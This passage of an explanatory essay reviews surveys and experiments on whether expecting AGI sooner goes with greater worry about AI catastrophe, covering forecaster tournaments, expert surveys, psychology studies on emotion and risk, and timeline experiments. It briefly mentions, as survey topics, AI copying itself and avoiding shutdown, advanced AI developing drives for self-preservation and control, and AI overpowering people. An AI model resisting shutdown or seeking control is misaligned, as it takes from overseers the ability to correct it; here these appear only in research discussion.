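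Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the risk if each event happened, and used their answers to calculate the implied risk if it did not. If the economy did grow that fast by 2070, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.5%. If it did not, the median concerned participant would still put it at about 20%. So even if each group were wrong about growth, the concerned group's estimate would be about forty times as high as the sceptics'. Ten participants would raise their risk estimate if such growth occurred, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some of those who would lower it thought that if AI had become so useful, people must have managed to control it.

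An earlier date did matter to some participants. One member of the concerned group, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Xander, said evidence of AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would raise his or her risk estimate from 35% to 45%, because it would mean shorter timelines. Others expected the same effect but thought finding the problem in time might offset it by helping people respond. Learning whether such evidence appears would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, even though this was one of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found for bringing the two sides together.

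### When AI overtakes people

The groups were centuries apart on one date. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over people as people have over other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long wait after powerful AI. Some important tasks might still need people even after AI could do more than 95% of cognitive work, and AI would need robots to gain power in the physical world. Powerful AI might also exist but not be widely used, because of its cost or because governments decided against it. The median sceptic put the chance of this by 2100 at 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned group thought that human-level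 AI would quickly speed up AI research, and that it could act through computer systems and people without needing robots.

Rosenberg and colleagues count timelines among the main causes of the disagreement, along with how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. But these timelines are mostly about when AI would overpower people, which is closer to losing control of AI than to reaching AGI, although some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad.

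Even this difference in dates probably explains only a small part of the gap in risk estimates. Suppose the concerned group saw an 80% chance of AI overtaking people by 2100, and the sceptics saw a 10% chance. If both groups thought such AI equally dangerous, the concerned group's risk estimate would be eight times the sceptics' estimate. It was about 170 times as high, so the rest of the gap would have to come from how dangerous each group thought such AI would be.

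Another set of forecasts treats timing and severity separately. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause one of a wider range of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

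Over a thousand years, the two groups' total risk estimates were fairly close, at about 30% and 40%. The sceptics expected most of the harm after 2100, so some of the original disagreement came from the 2100 deadline. But they also expected milder harm. Existential catastrophe made up more than half of the concerned group's risk estimate for the period before 2100 (20 of 35 percentage points), but less than 2% of the sceptics' estimate (0.12 of 7.6).

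With only 22 participants, these medians are imprecise. The groups also differed by profession, so the results partly compare superforecasters with AI safety researchers.

### Superforecasters' dates in 2026

Superforecasters have since come to expect AGI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks at no more than five times the cost. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if that happens, a median year of 2047. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly double what superforecasters gave for 2050 in the 2022 tournament, though the definition and the forecasters were different.

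Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the panel's AI experts, whose median forecast was 2050. They are also more optimistic about AI, as the panel's answers to two other questions show.

| Group | Median year for AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks | Expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
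| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

Among these three groups, those that expect faster progress are also more optimistic. As with the surveys of the public, though, group totals do not show whether the individuals who expect fast progress are the optimistic ones. Someone can also expect AI to be good for the United States on balance and still see a 10% chance of extinction.

The panel's experts include economists and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so they are not a continuation of the earlier concerned group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next survey in the series, in which panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The institute could match these estimates to the dates panellists gave in the spring and calculate the correlation between the two among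 people who were not chosen for their views on risk.

### AI as a tool or an agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference. About a tenth responded, rating nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In this survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

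The experts were split on the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, with 42% agreeing. That is not the share who expect AGI late, because agreeing also depends on how worried a person is. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, since it could come from someone who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it will be harmless, or from someone who expects it in 2090 and thinks people should start preparing now.

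Some people who agreed with the statement also took the danger seriously. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that AI could cause before AGI.

| Average agreement (1–5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
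| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The second statement is the best clue to when respondents expect AGI, because it does not mention danger and anyone who thinks existing methods are enough has a reason to expect AGI soon. Safety researchers were the most likely to agree with it and the least likely to call the risks overstated, which is consistent with a link between expecting AGI sooner and worrying more. But most of them came from a single fellowship programme, and their average scores are all exact multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Academics and industry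 professionals held similar views on existing methods, but industry professionals were somewhat more inclined to call the risks overstated.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AIs as tools without goals tended to think that we could always turn them off and that the risks were overstated. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

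These clusters group correlated statements, not people, so the experts may be spread along a scale between the two views instead of divided into two camps. Some of the correlations are unsurprising, since anyone who calls catastrophic risks overstated is unlikely to want researchers to be concerned about them. More usefully, beliefs about what AI will be like, such as whether it will have goals, were related to beliefs about danger.

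People who knew less about AI safety research were more likely to see AI as a tool. 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (keeping control of AI that is more capable than people) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project studied the arguments for weeks and understood them, but remained sceptical.

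### The dates people want

Field also reports that people with the tool view preferred "shorter AGI timelines". This refers to when they thought we *should* build AGI, not when they expected it, so it isn't evidence that those who expect AGI sooner worry less. Respondents chose from four options: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible.

When people want AGI can differ greatly from when they expect it. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 and fears it may want nobody to build it, while one who expects it in 2070 and sees little danger may want it sooner. Preferred timing had one of the survey's strongest correlations with how seriously people took the risk, but we would expect that if fear makes people want to wait. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn off AI that misbehaves, and those who never wanted it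 averaged 1.8.

### Four passages and no clear effect

Field also tested whether reading about AI could change experts' views. Each respondent rated the nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. In one passage, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described the danger of AI whose goals differ from ours. Another came from an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, mainly about the dangers of other technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, was a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

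Experts became slightly more concerned after reading the passages, but the data were too weak to show that the reading caused the change, or that any passage worked better than another. The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing.

Aschenbrenner's scenario did not clearly raise concern, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that making AGI seem close makes people worry more. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups of that size, comparing only the final ratings would reliably detect a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, but not much less. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the reading makes the study more sensitive, but it could still have missed a modest change. The groups would also no longer be comparable if sceptics were more likely to quit when given an alarming passage.

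There was also no proper manipulation check, because none of the nine statements was about when AGI will arrive. Some readers may have rejected the near date. When asked what was least plausible in their passage, several complained about naive extrapolation from past trends, which fits Aschenbrenner's argument better than the others. The passages differed in author, tone and subject as well as in how soon they placed the danger, so even a clear effect could not have been attributed to the date. An experiment that randomly changes only the date is a better test.

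### Whether beliefs about AI's nature also affect dates

Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool has a reason not to fear it, whenever it arrives. This belief could lower their worry without changing when they expect AGI. But it might also make AGI seem further away, in which case it would contribute to both the late date and the low worry.

For AI that matches people at cognitive work, Rosenberg and colleagues' results suggest that views on danger and views on dates have separate sources. The sceptics gave more weight to AI remaining a tool, yet they were just as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would exist by 2100. For AI that overtakes people, the belief that AI will remain a tool looks more like a common cause of less worry and later dates. If AI always remains a tool, it will never become the main force shaping the future, so this belief alone pushes the expected date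 of AI overtaking people back by centuries or to "never".

Some individuals linked AGI's timing to its danger. A sceptic called Gus thought extinction would require a sentient AI and doubted that scaling up existing models would produce one. Because of this doubt, Gus did not consider superintelligence inevitable by 2100, and the same doubt supported a lower estimate of the risk. In Field's survey, one respondent wrote that current language models cannot reason well enough to produce new knowledge and have no motives of their own. The first claim is a reason to expect AGI later, and the second is a reason to fear it less.

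A more general outlook could have the same effect. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. People who assume slow change will tend to expect both AGI and any disaster later, even if they have no firm view on whether AI will have goals.

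A separate source of worry weakens the correlation between dates and risk, while a common cause strengthens it. To tell them apart, researchers could also ask people whether AGI will have its own goals, and check whether the correlation disappears among those who agree.

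## Whether fear makes AGI seem nearer

If fear of AI makes AGI seem nearer, surveys will find that people who expect AGI sooner worry more, even if expecting it soon doesn't cause worry. Psychologists have tested two ideas that could explain such an effect. One is that a general feeling about a technology shapes every judgement people make about it, and the other is that strong emotion makes an event feel near. They used topics such as nuclear power, dentist visits and public dancing, and did not ask participants when a technology would arrive. Researchers have since tried to raise people's concern about AI itself, but none of the three studies described below measured when participants expected AGI.

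### How a feeling spreads between judgements

People tend to think that the riskier a technology is, the fewer benefits it has. In reality, risk and benefit often go together, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgements from an overall good or bad feeling about a technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

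To test this, they gave 213 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students rated each technology's risks and benefits on ten-point scales, read the texts, and rated them again. Each student's texts described only one of four things: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described federal regulators at every plant and an accident rate similar to that of other electricity producers, but did not mention benefits. The average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, as expected, but the benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02.

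Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average shifts in the two ratings had a correlation of -0.75, but individuals varied a lot. The text moved the intended rating in only half of all cases. Of those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45%, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people. The correlation between group averages was slightly stronger, at -0.87 in the US sample and -0.84 in the UK sample. Three of the four kinds of text clearly changed the judgement they did not mention.

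| What the text described | Judgement it did not mention | Average change in that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | -1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | -0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | -0.14 |

The last figure was close to zero, but the affect heuristic predicts a positive one, because people who learn that a technology is not very useful should like it less and see more risk in it. Information about risk seems to affect other judgements more easily than information about benefits does. This is relevant to AI because warnings about catastrophe are information about risk.

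Neither experiment tested whether feelings caused the changes. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may have reached their answers by reasoning, or may take "risky" to mean "bad". Someone who reads that federal regulators oversee every nuclear plant might reason that the government would only regulate something so closely if it were valuable.

### Quick answers

Finucane and colleagues also tested whether people rely more on feelings when they have little time to think. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half the students had 5.2 seconds per rating while a clock on the screen ran down, and the others had no time limit.

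Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students for each item, which averaged -0.37 with the time limit and -0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were -0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without it. When they instead calculated a correlation across the items for each student, the gap was smaller (-0.45 with the limit and -0.33 without it) and its statistical significance was borderline.

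This suggests a way to look for the affect heuristic in surveys about AGI. If one general feeling drives both when people expect AGI and how much they worry about it, the two should be more closely linked among respondents who answer quickly than among people like the forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, who spent weeks on the subject.

### What dislike of AI implies about the date

The affect heuristic doesn't clearly predict whether fear makes AGI seem nearer. A bad feeling about a technology should make its risks seem larger and its benefits smaller, but a date is not good or bad in itself. Someone who dreads AGI might find an early date more believable because an early arrival would be bad news. But in Finucane and colleagues' experiment, making a technology seem riskier also made it seem less useful, so someone who dislikes AI might dismiss it as overhyped and put AGI decades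 away. In Pauketat and colleagues' survey, people who saw AI as an existential risk were less inclined to think that chatbots have minds, which fits this second possibility.

The experiments better support the claim that a bad feeling about AI raises a person's risk estimate. That could explain why some people, like the ambivalent group in Sweden, expect AI to cause every kind of harm, but not why they would expect AGI sooner.

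### Emotion and felt distance

People usually feel stronger emotions about events that are happening soon than about distant ones, so a speech tomorrow is more frightening than one next year. Van Boven, Kane and colleagues proposed in *Feeling Close* (2010) that strong emotion about an event also makes it feel nearer.

In four of their six experiments, they asked people to describe an event either with feeling or as neutrally as possible, and then to rate how distant it seemed. The scales ran from 1 (very close) to 9 or 10 (very distant). The last column of the table shows the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation of their ratings.

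| Event | Participants | Distance after neutral description | Distance after emotional description | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An embarrassing moment | 40 | 6.66 | 4.90 | 0.85 |
| Last or next dentist visit | 63 | 6.11 | 5.00 | 0.52 |
| Something good or bad in the next three months | 84 | 6.02 | 4.57 | 0.62 |
| A mass shooting four days earlier | 34 | 4.60 | 3.35 | 0.72 |

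These differences are fairly large, but the samples were small. With 20 people in each group, an experiment would fail to detect a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations more than half the time, and when small experiments do detect an effect, their estimates of its size tend to be too high.

In the third experiment, some students described an event they were looking forward to, and others one they dreaded. Writing with emotion made good events feel 1.26 points closer and bad ones 1.24 points closer. But dreaded events felt about a point and a half closer than good ones, no matter how the students described them. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that bad events may arouse stronger emotions. The students also chose their own events, so the ones they dreaded may really have been sooner. *Influence of emotional valence on perceived psychological distance depends on emotional intensity* (Mei,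 Li and Wang, 2018) describes earlier findings on good and bad feelings as mixed and concludes that the intensity of the emotion matters.

Another experiment tested whether the emotion itself made an event seem closer. Van Boven and colleagues told 24 students that they would soon have to dance alone in front of a camera. While they waited, the students listened to whale songs. The researchers told some of them that the songs might cause anxiety, which gave those students another explanation for their nerves. Among the others, students with stronger negative emotions tended to feel that the dance was closer (r = -0.82 between emotion and distance). Among those told that the songs might cause anxiety, the correlation was positive but not statistically significant (r = 0.43).

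### Feeling near and expecting soon

In an experiment with 50 students, Van Boven and colleagues found that emotion made an event feel closer without noticeably changing when people expected it. They told about half of the students that each of them would dance alone to the song "Whip It" in front of an audience in 15 minutes, and told the rest that they would watch. The performers felt that the dancing was closer than the observers did, with average ratings of 3.64 and 4.88 (lower meant closer). But the two groups gave similar estimates of how many minutes were left, both with seven minutes to go and with one.

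Surveys about AGI ask for a year or a probability, which is more like estimating the minutes than rating how close an event feels. A person can feel that AGI is close and still answer 2045. Applying these findings to AGI dates is therefore an inference, and the dancing experiment counts against it.

However, the students knew that the dancing would start 15 minutes after they heard about it, so they only had to keep track of time. AGI has no scheduled date, and someone who has never thought about when it might arrive may guess from how near it feels. Emotion could then affect AGI forecasts even though it did not affect estimates of a few minutes, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

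### Pushing threats away

Fear could also make AGI seem further off. Van Boven and colleagues discuss earlier research in which people felt more distant from past selves they disliked than from ones they liked. People might similarly push a frightening future away. Van Boven and colleagues doubt that this applies to events in general, because distancing yourself from a past self protects your self-image in a way that distancing yourself from a dentist visit doesn't. In their experiments, emotional descriptions made even unpleasant events feel closer.

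Extinction may be different, since it involves a person's own death. Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defensive. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to argue that people minimise, avoid or reject talk of extinction. Deciding that AGI is a century away would be one way to do that. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are extending findings from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI.

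They also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve fear. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster may seem unrealistic to them. Someone who makes this mistake would expect AGI later than other people do and perhaps worry less about it, so the mistake would be a common cause of both.

A general sense that disaster is near could be another common cause, since people who have it might expect both AGI and an AI catastrophe soon, whatever they think of AI. Billet and colleagues report in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* that a third of Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime. In their main study of 1,409 participants, beliefs about the end of the world predicted how people perceived global risks, including technological ones. People who expect the end soon aren't necessarily afraid of it. The questionnaire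 measures how soon people expect the end separately from whether they think it will be good or bad, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

### Different patterns of dates

These ideas about emotion predict different patterns in when people expect AGI. The table shows invented averages for how many years away three groups of equal size expect AGI to be, on the assumption that enthusiasts worry least.

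| | People who dread AI | People without strong feelings | Enthusiasts | Correlation between years and worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad feelings bring AGI closer | 10 | 15 | 20 | Negative |
| Any strong feeling brings AGI closer | 10 | 20 | 10 | Zero |
| People push threats away | 20 | 15 | 15 | Positive |

In the second row, strong feelings halve the expected wait, but the correlation is zero because the most worried and least worried people both give early dates. If the sample contained few enthusiasts, the correlation would be negative, much like the one in the first row. A researcher therefore needs to compare all three groups instead of relying on one correlation. Two of these effects could also occur together and partly cancel out.

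Some people who don't dread AI also expect AGI early. Superforecasters, for example, are more optimistic about AI than the public and expect faster progress. That fits the idea that enthusiasm makes AGI seem closer, but superforecasters also have far more practice at forecasting, which could explain their dates just as well.

In one theory of emotion and judgement, the appraisal-tendency framework, fear makes people more pessimistic about risks, while anger makes them more optimistic. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025), a replication with 780 Americans, supported the theory for optimism in general, but not for optimism about negative events. People who are angry with AI companies may therefore judge AI risks differently from people who are frightened of AI, and a survey that measures only how "concerned" people are would group them together. The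 result for negative events also makes it less certain that fear would raise someone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

### A talk at Harvard

A more direct approach would be to make people more worried about AI and then ask when they expect AGI. The Harvard event in March 2026 shows that a single evening can raise risk estimates, at least among people who choose to come. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed the arguments with a moderator, who raised objections, before taking questions from the audience.

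The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of those ranges. A small shift in opinion could therefore move the median by 20 points. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

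Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, compared with none of the ten who called themselves experts. The newcomers could have been responding to arguments they hadn't heard before, but they may also have been more easily frightened. Without a control group, it is also hard to rule out that some people felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was one of the study's two authors.

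*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists every question in the two surveys, and none is about when AGI will arrive. Even if one had been, and people had predicted an earlier date after the event, this would not have shown that fear was the cause, because the discussion could have persuaded them that AI was progressing quickly.

### Alarming headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used random assignment and much larger samples. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

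The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

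In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. This fits the affect heuristic, since a bad feeling about AI should make every kind of harm seem more likely. But in the third experiment the increase was only 0.12 points and was not statistically significant after the correction.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including feelings towards AI and how powerful people thought it was. None was an expected date for AGI. The closest was a question about how likely various things were to happen within the next ten years, but the answer depends on both when people expect powerful AI and how dangerous they think it is.

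Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance of AGI within ten years and a 10% risk of catastrophe soon afterwards if it arrives. Her risk estimate for the decade is 2%. If alarming headlines raise it to 3%, she may now see a 30% chance of AGI in that time, or she may still see a 20% chance but think the risk given AGI is 15%. The headlines made AGI seem nearer only in the first case, and asking her only about the ten-year risk would not show which case it was.

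### Messages that make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the message in each set that would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

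People may have rejected the messages about extinction because they didn't want to think about dying. But they may also have found extinction implausible, or doubted that a petition could prevent it. Since people only chose between messages, the results can't show whether any message made them more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues do not report any expected dates for AGI.

### How to test the effect of fear

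Hoes and Gilardi could have gathered evidence on whether worry makes AGI seem nearer by adding one question to their experiments, about when participants expected AGI. The experiments already included alarming headlines, hopeful headlines and a control group. If only bad feelings make AGI seem nearer, people who read the alarming headlines should give earlier dates than the control group, and people who read the hopeful ones should not. If any strong feeling does, both groups of headline readers should give earlier dates. If people react to threats by imagining them further away, the alarming headlines should lead to later dates.

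If the 4,800 people in the third experiment were divided equally among the four groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as about a ninth of a standard deviation between any two groups.

However, headlines convey information as well as emotion. A story about AI escaping human control or curing a disease might convince readers that AI is more advanced than they had thought. They could then give earlier dates for AGI even if the story stirred no emotion.

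Van Boven and colleagues' writing task could reduce this problem. Everyone would read the same account of an AI catastrophe, then half would describe it with feeling and half as neutrally as possible. Because both groups would have the same information, emotion would be a much more likely explanation for any difference in when they expect AGI. Researchers should also ask how near AGI feels, since emotion might change that without changing the forecast year, as it did with the dancers.

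## An experiment that told people AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told random groups of Americans different dates for the arrival of "transformative AI" and then asked how worried they were. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, their earlier fears can't explain any difference in worry between the groups.

Menon and Zhang asked about losing jobs, not about extinction or losing control of AI, so their results don't directly show how a nearer date affects fear of an AI catastrophe. People who read nearer dates were generally no more worried than people who read distant ones. But the texts seem to have done little to change when people expected AI to take over jobs, which may be why the nearer dates generally didn't make them more worried.

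### What participants read

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no date.

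According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, participants then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's. They said how confident they were in those estimates, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies including a universal basic income, job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

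The design draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail. A nurse who expects to lose her job in two years might think about her mortgage, but if she expected to lose it in 36 years, she might think vaguely about the future of work. On this theory, people who read the 2026 text should have worried most and those who read the 2060 text least.

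### Which groups worried more

According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's paper, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

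When Menon and Zhang analyzed each group separately, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced wrote at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the abstract and with the 2060 result. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one. That doesn't follow, because the 2060 group could differ significantly from the control group, and the 2026 group not, without the two differing significantly from each other.

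Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose each of the four groups had 610 people, and worry was higher than in the control group by 0.08 standard deviations among people who read the 2026 text, 0.08 for the 2030 text and 0.15 for the 2060 text. In a simple comparison of averages, a group would have to differ from the control group by about 0.11 to pass the usual threshold for significance, so only the 2060 group would pass. The three groups combined would also pass, because their average increase would be 0.10 and a comparison with that many people needs only about 0.09. But the gap between the 2060 and 2026 groups would be 0.07, and chance would produce a gap at least that large between two identical groups more than one time in five.

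These numbers reproduce the whole pattern of worry that Menon and Zhang reported, yet they are compatible with all three texts having the same effect. The simplest reading is therefore that a warning about AI and jobs made people somewhat more worried, and that the year in the warning made no detectable difference.

According to ScienceBlog, the worry question was about job loss within the next decade. If so, anyone who fully believed the 2060 text had less reason to worry than someone who believed the 2026 text, because 2060 is well outside that decade. The rise in worry in the 2060 group then suggests that people reacted to the idea of AI replacing nurses and teachers and paid little attention to when it would happen.

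The lack of any effect on policy preferences is less surprising. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. A nearer date could also have conflicting effects on support for such policies. If AI will replace most workers in two years, a basic income looks more urgent, but a retraining programme may look like a waste of money because nobody would finish it in time.

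### Whether the forecasts changed expectations

The questions about when automation would reach people's jobs come close to a manipulation check, a test of whether readers believed the dates. UC Merced reported that participants who had read about rapid AI development predicted automation somewhat sooner, but that the texts did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The university did not say how many years the answers moved, and the result on worry is hard to interpret without that number.

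The combined result, a rise in concern, is some evidence that participants read the texts. It also shows that the experiment could detect at least some changes in concern. But people can take in a warning about nurses and software engineers without noticing the year, or notice the year and reject it.

Asking people about their jobs is also an imperfect way to check whether the text changed their beliefs about AI. A teacher might accept that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 and still expect to keep her job until she retires, because parents want their children to have a human teacher. It would be better to ask participants when they expect transformative AI and, separately, which year the text gave. Researchers could then distinguish people who rejected the forecast from people who missed it.

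### What groups of 610 people can detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 610 people in each group, the smallest difference between two groups that an experiment would detect 80% of the time is

2.8 × √(1/610 + 1/610) = 0.16 standard deviations

The square root is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. The 2.8 is 1.96, for the usual threshold of significance, plus 0.84, for an 80% chance of passing it.

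Suppose that expecting AI one year sooner raises worry by 0.02 standard deviations. That effect would be meaningful because, if expected dates have a standard deviation of ten years, it would produce a correlation of -0.2 between years until AI and worry, close to the -0.25 among the safety leaders at the 2026 summit. The table shows how often an experiment with 610 people per group would detect the effect, depending on how far apart the texts moved the groups' own expected dates.

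| Gap between two groups' expected dates | Difference in worry | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02 | 6% |
| 4 years | 0.08 | 29% |
| 8 years | 0.16 | 80% |
| 34 years | 0.68 | Almost 100% |

The experiment would almost certainly have detected the effect if everyone had fully believed the texts, which would have put the 2026 and 2060 groups 34 years apart. If the texts moved the groups only a year apart, the chance of detecting it was 6%, barely above the 5% rate at which such a test gives a significant result when there is no effect.

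A larger sample would not easily solve this, because detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations 80% of the time would take about 39,000 people in each group. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, on why AI has not become a polarising political issue, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Even with that many people split into four equal groups, the smallest difference an experiment could reliably detect would be about 0.07 standard deviations.

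Dividing the difference in worry by the shift in expected dates estimates how much each year matters. Suppose two groups of 610 people report the same average worry. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from -0.11 to 0.11 standard deviations. If their expected dates are ten years apart, each year changes worry by at most about 0.011 standard deviations, which rules out the assumed effect of 0.02. If their dates are one year apart, each year could change worry by as much as 0.11, more than five times the assumed effect, so the same null result would be nearly worthless.

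This calculation treats the shift in dates as known exactly and assumes that the text affects worry only by changing the date. The second assumption is doubtful for comparisons with the control group, because Menon and Zhang's combined result shows that the warning raised concern whatever the date. It is more reasonable for comparing the 2026 and 2060 groups, because both read about the same threat to the same professions.

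### Readers who move in opposite directions

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose half of the people who read the 2030 text had expected transformative AI in 2025 and the other half in 2035. If everyone moves halfway towards the forecast, the first group now expects AI two and a half years later than before and the second expects it two and a half years sooner, so the average stays at 2030.

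This could easily have happened in 2024. In Pauketat and colleagues' survey the year before, among people who gave a date for human-level AI, the median guess was five years away, or about 2028. For someone who already expected AI in 2028, the 2026 text was only slightly alarming, the 2030 text was slightly reassuring, and the 2060 text put AI more than thirty years later than they expected. But even 2060 may have seemed early to the many people who thought machines would never do their jobs.

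Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found opposing reactions of this kind in an experiment on automation in the United States and Germany. They gave randomly selected participants scientific findings about automation's likely effects on the labour market. This reduced concern overall, but responses depended on people's prior beliefs about the future of work, and the information moved their demand for policies in opposite directions.

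To look for such reactions, researchers can ask people for their expected date before giving them the text, then check whether worry rose among those for whom it was bad news and fell among those for whom it was good news. UC Merced mentions only the estimates that participants gave after reading, which can't show which way any reader's estimate moved.

### Whether people could believe 2026

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. In March 2024, the change forecast for 2026 was less than three years away. A reader who had seen no sign of AI replacing nurses at the local hospital could reasonably have dismissed that forecast, and perhaps the rest of the text.

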